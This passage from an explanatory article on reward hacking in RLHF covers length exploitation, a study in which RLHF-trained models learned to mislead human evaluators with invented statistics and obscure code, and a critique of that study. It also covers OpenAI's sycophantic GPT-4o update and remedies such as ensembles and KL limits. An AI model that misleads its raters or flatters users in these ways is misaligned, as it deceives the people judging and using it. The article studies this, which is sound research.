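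That test used an early reward model, but the later ones also had a weakness that a policy could exploit by writing longer summaries. When people edited summaries to make them better and shorter, the largest of the main reward models preferred the edited version 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges. The trained policies did write longer summaries. Adjusting for length cut their lead over the human-written summaries by about five percentage points, although labellers still preferred the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time.

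Methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

### Answers that mislead the rater

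If a reward model has learned its raters' blind spots, a policy trained on it may get better at fooling both people and the reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known right answers.

In the first task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

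The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot votes. For programming they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which resembled the evaluators' own checks. The table shows how the evaluators did before and after this training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

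| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. With the specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They put in at least as much effort as before, using their full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the programs after training.

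Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss because they contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and the invented evidence, which included statistics, was more convincing. The model's programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but usually failed an evaluator's first test.

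When the researchers rewarded the model for actually being correct instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### How ordinary was the training?

Wen and colleagues describe their training as a standard RLHF setup, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. In the question-answering task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The policy saw only the first part of the passage, and GPT-4o judged that in 86–88% of the examples this part didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. With so little information, the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it could still learn to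 argue persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both the reward model and the policy the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they kept Llama 3.1 but left out the missing text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't improve, but the original decline also depended on the choice of model or prompt.

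They didn't repeat the human evaluation, and they didn't retrain the policies for the specific reward model or for programming. Programming had milder problems. About a third of the task descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, although its paper didn't mention it. Raters often lack the time or knowledge to check an answer, as when Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded web addresses that didn't work. But a reward model that never has access to the evidence is an extreme case. The human results are still good evidence that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular policies, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has an effect of this size.

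### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A less controlled case comes from ChatGPT, a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind it, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

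OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

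This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data from the update. Its account suggests that user ratings likely contributed to the change, but doesn't show how much of it they caused.

The tests before release had mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and none of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and released it. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the training. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model that flatters them will score higher in both training and the trial.

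A thumbs-up may accurately record how someone felt about an answer at the time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Removing misclicks wouldn't have solved this problem, because the ratings measured momentary approval. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and block a launch over concerns about behavior, even when user trials look good.

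### Fresh ratings

As the endless rallies in Pong showed, a reward model needs ratings of the policy's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

β × d × ln k.

Going from one round to two adds 0.69 × β × d, but going from three to four adds only 0.29 × β × d. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

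Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the idea over four rounds, with a seven-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and a much smaller policy. Overoptimisation shrank with each round, though for most methods the gains levelled off after three. Some remained after the fourth round with every method they tried.

Training each new reward model on data from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives, perhaps partly because it provided more data. Each round covered 1,000 prompts, so by the fourth round the pooled data was four times as large as the latest batch. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was the safest choice, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

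New ratings correct a mistake only if the raters can recognize it. If the new raters also accept invented statistics or enjoy flattery, another round of ratings will reinforce the behavior.

### Several reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose three models give answer A scores of 9, 3 and 3, and answer B scores of 5, 5 and 4. A has the higher average, but B wins if the program uses each answer's lowest score, which protects against a large overestimate by one model.

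Ensembles reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members had differed since pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, than when they differed only in the final stage. Even then, all the members shared some weaknesses, which the policies exploited. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) draws the same distinction in its review of earlier work. Cautious scoring is particularly helpful when labels are noisy, because random errors differ between models. But if all three models in the example had learned to score apologies highly, A and B would both be full of apologies.

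### Limits on how far the policy moves

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving as far, but at any given distance the answers were no better than without it. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. The two findings are compatible, since a policy that stops near the point where answer quality peaks will do better than one trained far past it. In the 2025 paper, the penalty became unnecessary when the reward model had learned to score unfamiliar answers cautiously.

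Keeping a policy close to its starting model prevents it from learning much. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) makes this objection and proposes watching for signs of overoptimisation during training instead.

How long the lead should be depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September, derive a rule for this. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

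√(the smaller of ln M and K).

Increasing K beyond roughly ln M brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises ln M from 9.2 to 11.5, which extends the useful distance by only 2.3 nats and raises the possible gain by about 12%. The exact limit also depends on how well comparisons from one prompt carry over to others, so an engineer can't simply set K to ln M.

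The rule explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Random Bradley–Terry label noise lowers the gain that the theory guarantees but doesn't change the shape of the curve. However, the rater was again a large reward model, and the theory doesn't cover raters who share a bias.

A limit on KL can also fail when a reward model gives a few answers enormous scores, as *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) explains. Suppose one absurd answer has a probability of one in a million and a score of 1,000. If the policy raises that probability to 1%, its average score goes up by 10, but its KL goes up by only 0.08 nats because the other answers are almost as likely as before. Capping the scores would prevent this failure.

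*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out in its survey of remedies that none of these limits makes the reward itself more accurate. A stricter limit on optimisation would have made the April update less sycophantic, but the reward would still have favoured flattery.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Training a policy is expensive, so engineers would like to choose a reward model by testing it on answers of known quality. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides such a test, with 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and three other areas. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

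The researchers then checked whether the benchmark scores predicted how well reward models worked in use. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests, and the scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picks. They also trained policies by reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, and there the link was much weaker. Low scores gave some warning of poor results, but suitable reward models scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced policies of similar quality.

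How well the reward model matched the policy mattered more than its score. Results dropped sharply when the two came from different base models, or when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts than the policy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise engineers to apply the recipe of a successful reward model to their own base model, instead of using the top model as it is. They conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

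The difference between the two uses is what we would expect from the overoptimisation curves. Choosing the best of 16 answers moves only 1.8 nats from the starting policy, so the reward model mostly scores answers like those in a benchmark. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further. The comparison may understate the problem, because the researchers reported each policy at its best point during training. A reward model whose policy peaked early and then collapsed could look as good as one that stayed reliable.

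*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found the same gap. A higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better policy, and the reward model's resistance to exploitation mattered more. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much steadier with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.37 with the ranking of the policies they trained, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks. All the reported correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six reward models were compared. With so few, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

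*R-Align* (2026) used two reward models with similar benchmark scores to train the same eight-billion-parameter policy under the same conditions. In one run, the policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions, while in the other it collapsed. The reward rose steadily in both runs, so only the separate tests showed which policy was failing.
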